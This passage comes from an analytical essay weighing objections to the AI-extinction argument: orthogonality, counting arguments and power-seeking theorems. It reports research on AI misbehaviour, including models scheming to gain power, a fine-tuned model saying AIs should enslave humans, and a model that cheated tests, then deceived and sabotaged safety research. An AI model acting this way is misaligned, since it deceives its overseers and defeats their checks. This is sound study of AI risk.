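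One reader told Loosemore that the scenarios were "merely illustrative", and that the real claim was that there would be too many ways to fail for anybody to guard against them all. This is a fair description of the argument, but if refuting an example never counts against the general claim, critics need another way to test it, and the reader didn't suggest one.

Yudkowsky later added a note to an older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, denying that he or MIRI had ever said a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand. He wrote that the difficulty was getting it to want them. His 2011 answer to Hibbard, as Loosemore quotes it, partly supports his denial, since he warned there against imagining an AI that reads its own code and kindly reinterprets it. But in the smiling-face story, the system's training didn't distinguish a face from a tiny picture of one, so one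 can see why Hibbard and Loosemore took the story to be about misunderstanding.

### Armstrong asks for better critics

In 2013 Armstrong had drawn a lot of confidence from the failure of counter-arguments. In 2015 he planned to "steelman" the sceptics' position, which means putting it in its strongest form, and in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* he asked LessWrong readers for the most convincing arguments they had found for it.

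Many of the answers were familiar. Readers recommended Hanson on the many separate skills that make up intelligence and Karnofsky on tools, and linked to several essays arguing that superhuman AI was far off, but nobody named Davis or Loosemore. One reader said the institute's argument required too many things to be true at once. Another feared that engineered viruses would kill us first, which is a reason to work on viruses but not to think AI is safe.

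One of the best suggestions came from a reader's friend, who argued that progress in AI is slow, that computers may soon stop improving so quickly, and that programming an AI is among the hardest tasks an AI could learn. People would therefore spend some time, perhaps decades, using general but fairly stupid agents for ordinary work. These agents would misread their goals in all the ways the institute feared, but they would be too weak to do much damage, and researchers could learn from their mistakes. This is an argument against premises 6 and 7, and it would be reassuring if correct. Developers did start selling general agents of limited ability, but this period may turn out much shorter than decades because AI now writes a good deal of the code for its successors.

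The longest discussion concerned the brain. One commenter argued that the brain is a general learning system close to the physical limits of efficiency, so any practical AI will resemble it. The commenter concluded that we could raise AIs much as we raise children, test them in simulated worlds where they know too little to be dangerous, and copy only the kindest. An opponent replied that some children become sociopaths however well people raise them, and that a clever AI might find its way out of the simulation.

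The two then argued about animals. The opponent asked why parrots are better with language than cats, which have larger brains. The commenter offered to bet that parrots have more neurons in the relevant regions, then found research on bird brains that seemed to support him. The opponent said this was interesting and made sense. But on the physics of computation, he wrote that he didn't let forum posts change his mind about subjects he didn't understand, because he had "no way to distinguish experts from crackpots".

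That policy is sensible for one reader, but if most readers follow it, even a correct technical objection has almost no chance of being recognised on a forum. In the earlier example, an expert's detection probability was 0.12 when readers recognised half of all good objections. If they recognise one in twenty, it falls to 0.012. Even if Armstrong's request brought in better objections, it couldn't supply people able to judge them.

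### What the sceptics had tested

Brooks began with *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films in which computers murder people. Searle had read Bostrom's book and still described superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us". Pinker wrote about despots and psychopaths, and Ng about evil AI. They argued against such machines successfully and fairly easily, but Bostrom had described a different kind.

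The critics were only partly to blame. Brooks was answering real newspaper articles about malevolent AI. Motherboard presented his essay as a contest with the alarmed celebrities and called it an "internet suplex", after the wrestling throw. MIRI acknowledged that most AI researchers were hearing the arguments indirectly, and that some had seen only "melodramatic headlines and tweets".

The likelihood ratio applies to sceptics as it does to believers. Suppose a newspaper story about killer robots would convince a sensible researcher 2 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 1 per cent of the time if it isn't, the same chances as for an expert who has heard only a summary. Fifty independent stories that fail to convince her would divide the odds of danger by only about 1.7, and fifty stories that repeat one another would provide little more evidence than one. A researcher who became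 confident in 2015 that AI was harmless because such stories hadn't convinced her made the same mistake as a believer who became confident by answering people who proposed unplugging the machine.

She may also have been less receptive to the better argument. In McGuire's experiments, students who had seen objections refuted best resisted those same objections, and in some experiments they also resisted new ones better. A researcher who mistakes Bostrom's argument for the film plot will think she has already seen it refuted. And if she assumes that journalists print the strongest available evidence, weak stories will lower her estimate of the danger, as a weak stick did in the game with the judge.

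Sceptics' own arguments have had little testing either. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that critics of the idea mostly write in newspapers, blogs and social media, and that hardly any scholarly publications develop their position rigorously. Davis's review and Thorstad's work are exceptions, as is the paper by Müller and Cannon. Swoboda and colleagues therefore wrote out three popular arguments as premises and conclusions. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, so the sceptics were again relying partly on an opponent to state their case.)

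The first is the Distraction Argument. Its proponents hold that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns politicians' attention to the future. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that the talk caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, and the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply.

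Regardless of that reply, the Distraction Argument fails the second test for a strong objection to AI risk. Claims about extinction could be correct even if they distracted everybody from present harms. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a more relevant objection in a 2024 interview, when she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. Davis had given a reason for this view ten years earlier, and MIRI had answered that understanding our values is not the same as caring about them.

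## Later objections to the orthogonality thesis

Mitchell doubts that a superintelligence would be indifferent to our values. This is a doubt about the orthogonality thesis, and its force depends on how one reads the thesis. People have read it in three ways. On the possibility reading, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. On the likelihood reading, all these pairings are about equally likely, so an AI with goals we would welcome would be a fluke. On the separability reading, the methods engineers use to build AI can produce ability separately from goals, so an AI could have the ability they wanted and a goal they didn't.

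Bostrom stated only the possibility reading, but the name he chose suggests the likelihood reading, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. The difference matters most for premise 6, that the systems' goals will be wrong. The possibility reading would mean only that premise 6 could be true, while the likelihood reading would make it nearly certain.

### Armstrong's defence and its target

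Stuart Armstrong wrote the fullest early defence of the thesis in 2013. In the draft he posted on LessWrong, *General purpose intelligence*, he said he was writing mainly for philosophers and arguing against the instinctive view that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". He said he would consider the paper a success if it forced people who held this view to argue for it.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the finished paper, Armstrong used the word "convergence" for the view that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. He cited two people who held versions of this view. András Kornai had started from a philosophical argument that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being, and Mark Waser thought that certain moralities would attract any AI that began with a few mild constraints. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman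 had attacked much the same view in 2010, in "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence".

Armstrong's argument against convergence has roughly four steps:

1. Theorists can already describe an ideal agent, AIXI, that pursues whatever reward it receives as well as any agent can. It needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it.
2. Imagine asking such an agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. If the agent could succeed, a highly intelligent machine with goal G is possible.
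3. Humans have had an enormous range of goals, from sainthood to serial murder. If we can build human-level AI at all, we can probably give it any goal that a human has had, and many others besides.
4. Suppose somebody builds an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask it what each possible action would lead to, and choose the best. The two together would be a superintelligence with goal G.

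Anyone who denies the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis has to say that, for some goal G, a human society could never build an efficient machine that pursued G, even with a million years, vast resources and every reason to succeed. This is very hard to believe, and Armstrong's case against convergence is good.

The thesis has almost no bearing on how often such machines would arise. Armstrong said as much in a short section on its implications for AI designers. He wrote that real developers would use particular methods that "will likely focus on a narrow target in the space of goals", so the thesis was useful to them mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence alone. He came close to the question of likelihood only once, when he asked why failed attempts to instil a goal should be expected to cluster around a few goals instead of scattering over many, but he did not pursue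 it.

Armstrong also named a weaker opposing view, "incompleteness", which holds that no superintelligence we build could have certain large categories of goals. Even this view would contradict the thesis, and Armstrong admitted that his arguments worked less well against it. He spent most of his effort on the more extreme opposing view.

### Garfinkel on training

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Armstrong's institute, challenged the step from possibility to likelihood in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The interview came out in 2020, but Garfinkel explained in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode* that it had been recorded about a year earlier, so his objection dates from about 2019.

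Garfinkel thought that making an AI capable and giving it the right goals would probably go together, because the same training shapes both and developers don't choose a goal after the machine is finished. A household robot that tidies a room by throwing everything out of the window hasn't yet learned to tidy, and its makers would keep training it until it did. Garfinkel also denied that we can predict what engineers will build from the number of possible destructive systems. Most ways of piling steel and concrete across a river would collapse under a lorry, but engineers rarely build bridges that do.

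Garfinkel did not reject the possibility reading. In the discussion that followed the interview, he said that orthogonality was not incorrect as people usually formulate it, but was far from sufficient to establish a high level of risk.

One defender answered with an analogy. We can be very confident that the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy does not have continents shaped like ours, even though Earth is the only such planet we have seen up close, because Earth's map is a tiny part of the space of possible maps. The defender argued that goals compatible with human survival are likewise a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so the burden of proof falls on whoever expects AI to turn out well. His opponent replied that nobody understands the space of goals well enough to say that all but a small part of it leads to disaster. The analogy also leaves out Garfinkel's main point,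 that nobody is trying to make distant planets look like Earth.

A better reply is that training does shape goals, but may not do so precisely. Developers can reward only the behaviour they see. If two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, developers can't tell which one the robot has learned, and the difference may appear only later. Yudkowsky had told Hanson something similar in 2008. This reply makes premise 6 plausible again, but it gives no reason to think that the goal would be random.

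Garfinkel's objection passes all four tests for a strong objection, and everything it needed was available before 2015. Armstrong had stated its main premise in his own 2013 paper, Karnofsky had suggested a version in 2012, and Goertzel had complained in 2010 that the institute treated a possible disaster as a probable one. The success of machine learning after 2012 did make the objection more persuasive, because a reader who pictured programmers typing a goal into a finished mind could more easily have imagined them typing the wrong one.

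### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon argued that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control relies on general intelligence, the kind humans have, but to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning between its premises, so they tried using one sense throughout.

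In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon considered two premises of the argument for AI risk: that superintelligent AI is possible, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal (orthogonality). They argued that if both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and somebody brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. A machine that greatly exceeded us in every domain, they said, should be able to do this too.

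If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays Go better than any human but has no information about anything outside the board. To threaten anybody, it would have to reason about the world beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that could do this would not also consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

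Häggström replied two months after the paper appeared that the machine could have both thoughts. Being able to consider a statement is different from accepting it, and a more intelligent agent is in fact less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. To decide whether another goal would be better, an agent needs some standard of "better", and until it has changed its goal, the only one it has is the goal itself. A machine that wants paperclips will therefore nearly always keep that goal, for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. (He allowed for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that promises a mountain of paperclips in return for a change of goal.)

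A LessWrong reader made the same point with a human in the machine's place. In the reader's example, you learn that everyone around you is an unconscious simulation, and that the real human race, including your children, will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe black and seize whatever power helped. If somebody told you that fair play is more honourable, you could fully understand the remark and reflect on it at length, and you still wouldn't waver.

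Häggström acknowledged that his reply assumes an AI can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the critics doubt. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't notice that some other goal was worthier, he answered that it would then never have been a paperclip maximiser. He later conceded that this was somewhat circular. He thought the critics' best response was moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. But their argument would also require that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover those truths, and that discovering them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three are true, humans may not be safe, since Müller and Cannon themselves thought there were some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

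Only part of the objection is strong. The claim that a machine able to reflect would abandon a bad goal is a more careful version of the convergence view, and Omohundro and Bostrom had already explained why an agent would protect its goals. Müller and Cannon's question about AlphaZero is better. Skill at one task, however great, isn't dangerous by itself, so anyone who accepts the risk argument has to explain how a system would acquire the wider understanding that would make it dangerous. Training on most of what humans have written turned out to supply much of that understanding.

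Critics could have made this objection in 2012, nine years before it appeared. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the instrumental definition of intelligence that Müller and Cannon quote, and Omohundro's chess robot would have been as good an example as AlphaZero. Müller was also as well placed as anybody to raise the objection, because he edited the journal issue that included Bostrom's 2012 paper.

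### Belrose and Pope on counting goals

The likelihood reading usually appears as a counting argument: far more goals would be bad for us than good, so an AI will probably have a bad one. Joe Carlsmith used a version of this in a 2023 report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can gain power later. He argued that almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so other things equal, we should expect schemers.

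Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Researchers had trained a neural network to add two four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992), or about 10^430,096,561

Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every new problem. The network still learned to add, although the counting argument implies that it should have memorised its examples and failed at everything else.

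Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks lay close to the good network that ordinary training finds, which got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. So for these classifiers the possibility reading is true, because bad networks exist, but the likelihood reading is false, because ordinary training finds a good one.

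Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when one has no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. The standard illustration is Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, applies to AI goals. Suppose one draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Choosing a line "at random" therefore has no definite meaning until one specifies the method, and the same is true of choosing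 an AI's goal at random.

It helps to separate what counting supplies from what it leaves out:

odds of a good goal = (number of good goals / number of bad goals) × (how strongly training favours a good goal over a bad one)

Suppose one goal in a billion is good. If training favours a good goal over a bad one by a factor of ten billion, the odds are 10 to 1 that the AI's goal is good. If the factor is only a million, the odds are 1,000 to 1 against. Counting goals provides only the one-in-a-billion figure, and even that changes if one divides up the goals differently.

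The best reply on LessWrong was that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training searches over settings of a network, so those are what should be counted, and many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Among programs 1,000 bits long, a goal that takes 20 bits to write leaves 980 bits free, while one that takes 50 leaves 950, so about a billion times as many programs have the shorter goal. Counted this way, networks should learn simple rules such as addition, and the parody fails. But "be helpful to humans" may well take more bits than many disastrous goals. The commenter added that an AI that understood its situation could scheme to do well in training whatever its goal was, so good performance would not rule out the simple bad goals. After reading this, one reviewer who had planned to give Belrose and Pope's post a 9 lowered the score to 1.

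That reply defends the counting argument only by adding a theory of what training favours, and it also depends on the assumption that the AI is already able to scheme. The commenter accepted that without this assumption, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

Carlsmith made a more modest defence in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He argued that if all you know is that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, you should give substantial weight to his having eaten Chinese food. Learning that Bob plays golf, even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, shouldn't change that weight much. But if you learn that he hates Chinese food, the number of restaurants hardly matters. Carlsmith said that good evidence about what training favours could likewise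 quickly outweigh any count. He also pointed out that his report gave two other arguments for scheming, which Belrose and Pope had not discussed.

Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their case against counting arguments doesn't support so low a figure, because refuting one reason to expect scheming doesn't show that it almost certainly won't happen. To support the figure, they relied on a brief list of ways networks seem ill-suited to scheming. One was that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly once it sees a chance to escape.

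They also attacked the separability reading. Carlsmith had described analyses in which an AI has a "goal slot" whose contents one could replace without changing the rest of the machine. Belrose and Pope quoted Beren Millidge, who argued that such a design is inefficient because the machine has to keep knowledge useful only for goals it doesn't have. *Orthogonality is Expensive*, a summary of Millidge's argument, places full separation at one end of a trade-off and real systems at various points along it. This is a good reason not to expect a cleanly separate goal slot, but it doesn't show that a system whose goals and abilities are thoroughly mixed will have good goals.

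Belrose and Pope's objection is strong, and it is the only one of the three that needed evidence unavailable before 2015. The philosophical half was old, since Joseph Bertrand published his paradox in 1889. But their parody works only if everybody knows that its conclusion is false. In 2008 many researchers would have accepted that conclusion, because a standard 2006 textbook warned that models with more parameters than data points would fit their examples and fail on new ones. The success of very large networks refuted that expectation. An early critic could have said that counting proves nothing without a theory of how developers choose, but couldn't have pointed to a case where counting had failed so badly.

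The dispute continued in 2026. A commenter on the May post argued that nearly any way of dividing up the possibilities gives friendly goals a tiny share unless it builds in very specific information. The author replied that most genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce a creature without legs, yet mice have legs because evolution selected for them. But the author agreed that counting gives some evidence, and the commenter thought that almost all the work was in finding out how training changes the odds. By then they were mostly arguing about the second factor.

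### Goals that trained models have acquired

Experiments can now provide some evidence about that second factor. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran skilfully to the right and ignored it. Another commenter raised this experiment against counting arguments.

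This supports the separability reading, since the program kept its ability while pursuing the wrong goal, but it counts against the likelihood reading, because "go right" is about as close to the intended goal as a wrong goal can be. Placing the coin at random in about two per cent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem, even though a vast number of strange goals would still have fitted everything the program had seen.

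Research on language models provides similar evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It mostly disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

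A small amount of training had greatly changed the model's dispositions while leaving it able to write and reason, which again supports the separability reading. But the model behaved like a recognisable human villain rather than acquiring random goals, probably because it had learned from human writing that people who secretly sabotage code tend to be bad in other ways. The result also suggests that good dispositions may occur together, as Garfinkel would hope.

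Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found a case that fits Garfinkel's argument less well. They trained a model on real programming tasks whose automatic tests it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Training had shaped ability and goals together, as Garfinkel expected, but for the worse, because the tests rewarded cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away.

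These experiments are about dispositions, and a model that talks like a villain for a few paragraphs may have no lasting final goal in Bostrom's sense. They are not evidence for or against the possibility reading, which hardly anyone in the later debate denied.

### Which reading the early critics tested

By 2015, the possibility reading had met mainly weak objections. Critics usually argued that intelligence brings morality with it, which Armstrong could answer from first principles. The weakness of these objections matters little for confidence in the possibility reading, because Armstrong's argument is convincing on its own. The later and better critics either accepted the possibility reading or, like Müller and Cannon, attacked it with a more careful version of the old objection.

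The early debate, however, gave very little support to the likelihood reading. A critic who argues that a superintelligence must be moral cannot expose a flaw in the claim that bad goals are probable, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is 1 however many such critics fail. Goertzel and Karnofsky had raised the better question of how likely bad goals were, but the institute's replies to Karnofsky did not address it. Anyone who became confident by 2013 that AI would *probably* have bad goals, because the critics of orthogonality kept losing, was relying on a debate about whether such goals were possible.

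## Later objections to instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence also has a modest version and an ambitious one, and Armstrong was among the first to distinguish them. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) reviewed five predictions, including Omohundro's claim that advanced AIs would develop drives to protect themselves and gather resources. They submitted the paper in March 2013, four months before Armstrong attributed most of the strength of the case for AI risk to the failure of its critics.

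### Four unproved assumptions

Armstrong posted the part about Omohundro on LessWrong as *AI prediction case study 5*. He and his co-authors thought Omohundro had come close to proving that an AI of an ordinary design *could* develop the drives, since each step makes the chess robot better at chess. The claim that such an AI very probably *would* develop them needed four more assumptions:

1. Superintelligent AIs would have different motives from a large share of humanity, or else ordinary people would develop the drives too if they became superintelligent.
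2. An AI would gain more than it lost by turning itself into a consistent maximiser of expected utility.
3. AIs with utility functions would be similar enough for one prediction to cover nearly all of them.
4. AIs would have the drives so strongly that they would sacrifice anything else to their goals.

The first assumption is there because many people turn down powerful careers and make little effort to reason better. One reader thought some of this evidence was poor, because somebody who gives up a little mental sharpness for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as a rational agent should. Similarly, people who spend their wages on a trip to Tahiti may still have worked for the money.

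On the second assumption, Omohundro had argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be tricked into giving up its assets for nothing, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Armstrong and his co-authors replied that people buy pointless extended warranties but rarely let anyone cheat them repeatedly, so the pressure on a similarly careful AI would be weak. The AI might also fear the change, because a strict maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out. The third assumption matters because any series of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function can be complicated enough. We therefore can't predict anything from the claim that an AI is a maximiser until we know roughly what it maximises.

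These are strong objections by the four tests. Yet in the same case study, Armstrong and his co-authors counted critics' failures as evidence that AIs would behave dangerously. They said these critics had offered "easy" ways to remove the danger, some of them in question sessions at conferences. Someone who proposes an off switch hasn't questioned whether an AI's drives would be strong, so refuting that proposal doesn't support the fourth assumption.

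### How strong the pressure is

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, extended the point about weak pressure to the whole argument. She accepted that several forces push AI systems towards pursuing goals, including customers who want work done without supervision. But she argued that these forces are finite, and that nobody had measured them or knew how goal-directed a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

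Grace pictured a range of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, and a better one also controls the windows. The one at the far end keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. A machine can be very useful without being near that end. Grace imagined a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy reliably without looking for new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

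Even a system that tries to become consistent may not succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

Grace also doubted that customers would pay for the most single-minded systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. The usual argument that AI would seek power does require some single-mindedness. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* states this condition as a requirement that some part of the AI's motivation focus on causing outcomes in the world.

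Grace expected that, if she was right, demand might be mainly for systems like the GPT models of the time, which turned an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Demand has instead moved strongly towards agents, so one of the forces she listed was powerful. That doesn't show that anything is pushing those agents towards the far end of the range of goal-directedness.

### A theorem about keeping options open

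Other researchers tried to replace Omohundro's informal argument with mathematics. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, both at MIRI, modelled a universe divided into regions. In their model, an agent that doesn't care about a region strips it of resources whenever it gains more resources than it uses, and an agent that cares a little does the same if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, found this plausible but unsurprising, and compared it to his grinding coffee beans every morning. The model also doesn't specify how much weight the designers give to the region where people live.

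The best-known result is a theorem by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they published in its final form in 2021. A simplified version of their main example shows how it works. An agent has three possible first moves, and it can't undo any of them. It can switch itself off, go left into a room with one place to settle, or go right into a room with two. It is patient, so all that matters is the reward at the place where it ends up. Take any four different rewards and assign them to the four places in all 24 possible ways:

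| First move | Places the agent can end up | Assignments for which the move is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 6 of 24 |
| Go left | 1 | 6 of 24 |
| Go right | 2 | 12 of 24 |

Staying on is optimal for 18 of the 24 assignments. If there were 99 places to settle besides the off state, staying on would be optimal for 99 per cent of the possible assignments.

The proof pairs reward assignments by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes switching off the best move, swapping the reward of the off state with that of a place on the right makes going right the best move. Every assignment that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours going right. Some assignments that favour going right have no partner, because the right-hand room has another place that the swap does not use.

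Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in *s*, and the first factor keeps the total finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in any of *n* places, including the one it is in, has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1), so a state with two such places has a power of 2/3.

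The theorem applies only to an agent that always acts optimally in a finite, fully observable world with enough symmetry for the swaps to work. "Most" gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, but Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards. They conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but said they did not yet formally understand when or why seeking power would disempower others.

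Turner later warned against using the theorem to predict real AI systems, because trained agents may not look much like optimal ones. His 2022 essay "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" argued that reward shapes a network during training without necessarily becoming the network's goal. In "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong" (2024), he was still concerned about agents that people build deliberately, but saw too little evidence that future language models would threaten humanity unless somebody directed them towards large-scale tasks.

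### Thorstad on wanting power and taking it

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also disputes the intelligence explosion, thinks people have run three different claims together. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them roughly as follows:

- Some things, such as money and power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
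- They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's definition moves from the first claim to the second, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Thorstad points out that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power needn't destroy all its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. This point restates the fourth assumption from 2013 more carefully.

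Thorstad's sharpest argument against Turner's theorem changes the example. Replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the table above, 97 such states would bring the number of places to 100, and entering Dreamland would be optimal for 97 per cent of assignments. Someone who trusts the count has to conclude that most agents would happily go and count sheep, in which case engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. Someone who replies that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much alike has admitted that the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do. The off state then loses its significance too. (Bertrand's paradox causes the same trouble for counting goals.)

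He also denies that an agent must have been lucky to turn out good. Suppose an agent values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways to reassign these values among the four actions would make the agent a criminal, but the agent's upbringing did nothing close to reassigning them at random.

Neither argument undermines Omohundro's chess robot example, because it starts with a machine whose goal is known and doesn't rely on counting. The theorem was supposed to give us a reason to expect the same behavior from machines whose goals we don't know, but Thorstad shows that it adds very little.

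His own reassurance is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, but not that the model would avoid every such plan while working.

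### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow conceded more to Bostrom than most critics do. He imagined a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He set aside whether Sia needs to have desires at all and whether training her for a task would make her want to do it, though he considered both doubts fair. He then asked what rationality alone would lead us to expect.

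Given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. On these assumptions, whether she would rather seize a power station or leave it alone is a coin toss. With three or more options some biases appear, where a bias means that she chooses one of *n* options with a probability above 1/*n*. Gallow found three:

- Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. The effect can be small. In one illustration with three options, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
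- She leans towards options that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize a day from a known series of ten, and taking one ends the game. She takes the first only if it happens to be her favourite, so nine times in ten she waits.
- In many decisions she leans against changing her desires. Gallow explained to readers that this is different from wanting to keep them, because if she dies she hasn't changed them.

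The second bias is different from a drive to survive, though the two can look alike. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so she will probably play. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better reasoning, and judged the thesis "mostly false".

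Gallow's result depends heavily on how he samples desires. In his model, how much an agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. But an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will normally like one with a million and one. Real agents tend to value similar worlds similarly, which is why a factory or a bank balance is useful for so many goals. Gallow's argument is therefore good against the claim that convergence follows from rationality plus complete ignorance of the agent's goals, but much weaker against the claim that the goals AIs are likely to have would usually make resources worth gathering.

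Other philosophers have objected to particular steps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes goal preservation, the item Gallow thought most plausible. It argues that an agent that drops its goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. That may be right about whether the agent is irrational, but it doesn't change the prediction for the chess robot, which still cares about chess when it makes the decision.

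### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney thinks that Gallow and Thorstad exposed a gap in the argument but did not show that its conclusion is false. Tarsney's own model covers decision trees of any finite size and any agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals.

For such an agent, a position is as good as the best prospect it offers. If one position offers everything another does and more, no agent can do worse by choosing it, whatever it wants. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But few real choices are that simple. A larger data centre and a better reputation each make possible some things the other doesn't, and we can't say which gives an AI more power until we know what it wants. Tarsney proves that no version of power that is useful for most goals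 can rank every set of options.

The prediction is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Suppose one option gives it a 95 per cent chance of being able to bring about any outcome it likes. If its best possible outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0, that option is worth at least 0.95 to it whatever its goals are, so it will be tempted unless it already expects to get almost everything it wants. Humans rarely have such an opportunity, but a superintelligence might.

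This partly answers Thorstad, whose examples are people with ordinary opportunities, but only if the agent doesn't mind how it gets its power. If it dislikes seizing control itself, no outcome that follows the seizure can be its favourite, so the power it would gain isn't absolute by its own standards. Whether training produces agents with such a dislike is a question about premise 6, and Tarsney says it is unclear how hard it will be to train agents to have it.

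### Tests on language models

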